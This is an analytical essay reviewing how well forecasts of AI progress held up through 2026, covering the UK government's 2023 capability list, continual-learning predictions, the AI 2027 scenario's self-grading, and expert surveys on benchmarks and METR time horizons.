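In 2023, the UK government named six abilities that future systems would need to be more generally capable. The table compares the government's description of models at the time with evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Ability | Models in 2023 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced memory | Very long prompts reduced accuracy and raised costs | Million-token windows and near-perfect recall of planted text, but months of work don't fit | Much better, incomplete |
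| Improved planning and reasoning | Passed some exams but often failed simple problems | Models finish some tasks that take a person a working week | Much better |
| Improved accuracy | Made regular errors and couldn't check their own work | Reasoning models find many errors in written mathematics, but agents rarely recover fully from their mistakes | Better, incomplete |
| More autonomy | Early agents such as AutoGPT often got stuck in a loop | Agents complete long, well-specified tasks but do badly on work that needs judgment | Much better |
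| Improved understanding of the physical world | Some success with questions about objects | In October 2025, the best models were barely above chance at spotting impossible events in videos | Unclear |
| Some ability to self-improve after deployment | Use by customers didn't change the weights | Models write their own notes, and Cursor trains Composer on its users' work | Depends on the definition |

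Most of the list has come true if "enhanced" and "improved" mean better than in 2023. But the government also wrote that most definitions of AGI would require these abilities, and several are still missing by that higher standard. AISI's interviewees named reliability, long tasks and adaptability as weaknesses two years later, so the list identified lasting problems.

The list was also fairly safe as a forecast. It gave no dates, and it can't be given a Brier score because it gave no probabilities. The government said it wasn't clear which capabilities would develop or when. The list was most useful as a set of things to measure, and the government suggested measuring them.

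### Did anyone solve continual learning in 2026?

Sholto Douglas expected a "satisfying" solution in 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz expected it to be clear within the year that skills and context were good enough. As of late November 2026, whether these forecasts had come true depended mainly on what counts as satisfying or good enough.

| What counts as continual learning | Did it exist by late November 2026? |
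|---|---|
| A system keeps lasting notes or skills | Yes, and it did before either prediction |
| A product's weights change with its users' work | Yes, in Cursor's Composer, which isn't a frontier model |
| A frontier model's weights keep changing with one customer's work | No known product |
| A model gains as much from six months in a job as a person would | Nobody has published a suitable test |

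The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses a strict definition that requires the weights to change, while Pacchiardi and colleagues also count in-context learning and memory features.

Mowshowitz's prediction can come true under the broad definition, but only if the result is also good enough. Models that complete week-long tasks are some evidence that it is, although those tasks don't test whether a model improves over months. His claim that this would be *clear* looks wrong, since Dwarkesh Patel was still arguing in August that notes couldn't replace learning in the weights. Douglas's prediction looks false if a solution has to be a released frontier model that learns in its weights. If "satisfying" means good enough for Anthropic's own researchers, outsiders can't tell whether his prediction came true.

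Patel predicted that developers would release something in 2026 that they *called* continual learning. This was easier to fulfil, because developers could make it true by relabelling a memory feature. Nathan Lambert predicted that models' use of context would start to look magical within 18 months. That period ends in February 2027, and people will disagree about what looks magical.

### AI 2027's predictions

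*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a fictional leading AI developer. In the scenario's late 2025, developers frequently update models with more data or partly retrain them after their initial training. By its early 2027, the leading model trains almost continuously and its weights change every day.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) treats the project's own late-2025 claim as correct. It cites more frequent releases and signs that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were continuations of the same base model, though it acknowledges that outsiders generally guess this and that it is unconfirmed. One reader would have given the claim only a B or B-minus because it didn't define "frequently", which the reader had taken to mean every day or week. The claim was right if a new version every few months counts as frequent, but wrong for the main chatbots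 of 2025 if it means something close to online learning.

The claim about early 2027 is more specific but may be harder to check. Cursor has shown that a company can release updated weights several times a day, but the scenario describes a leading developer's internal model, which the developer could train every day without telling anyone.

In early 2026, the authors also estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. That figure averages the categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. They preferred 65% because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. On SWE-bench Verified, one of the clear misses, they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

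*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90%. The new estimate excludes the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which the earlier one included. Removing a missed benchmark prediction would raise the average, but removing predictions that were on schedule could lower it.

In the scenario, the daily weight updates arrive about 21 months after publication. If progress runs at 90% of the predicted pace, they would arrive around March 2027, at 75% around August, and at 65% around December. These dates assume that a particular training method will keep the same pace, relative to the scenario, as revenue, benchmark scores and computing power, which is doubtful for an advance that may need a new idea.

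The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved quickly. The group defines an "automated coder" as an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because METR had published a new version of its test and results for new models. Updating on evidence is sensible, but a date that moves by more than a year in one quarter is a poor basis for a plan that needs a firm deadline.

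In 2026, the authors also clarified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or a developer slows development, an advance that arrives late won't show that the forecast was wrong. To score such forecasts fairly, people need to agree in advance on what counts as a slowdown.

### Do experts underestimate progress?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has found that its experts tend to expect slower AI progress than actually occurs. In late 2025, it asked them how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI concluded that the median expert was "substantially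 underestimating" progress, and noted that experts and superforecasters had also predicted too little progress on three earlier benchmarks.

By the question's rules, the 2026 forecast was much too low. It is less certain how much better the model had become because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had together solved three. A score of 33% on so few problems is compatible with an underlying success rate of about 15% to 58%.

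The results on task length are similar. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to both forecasts. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

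The same experts could still be right about AGI. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. FRI's definition requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A model could reach an eight-hour horizon on software tasks years before it met that standard.

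The experts' record is a reason to expect better retrieval from long contexts and self-correction in mathematics to arrive earlier than forecast, since both have automatic tests that developers can work towards. The record is a much weaker guide to when models will learn from deployment. No common benchmark measures how much a model improves over six months in a real job, and a developer with a working method might still delay its release because of cost, privacy or safety.
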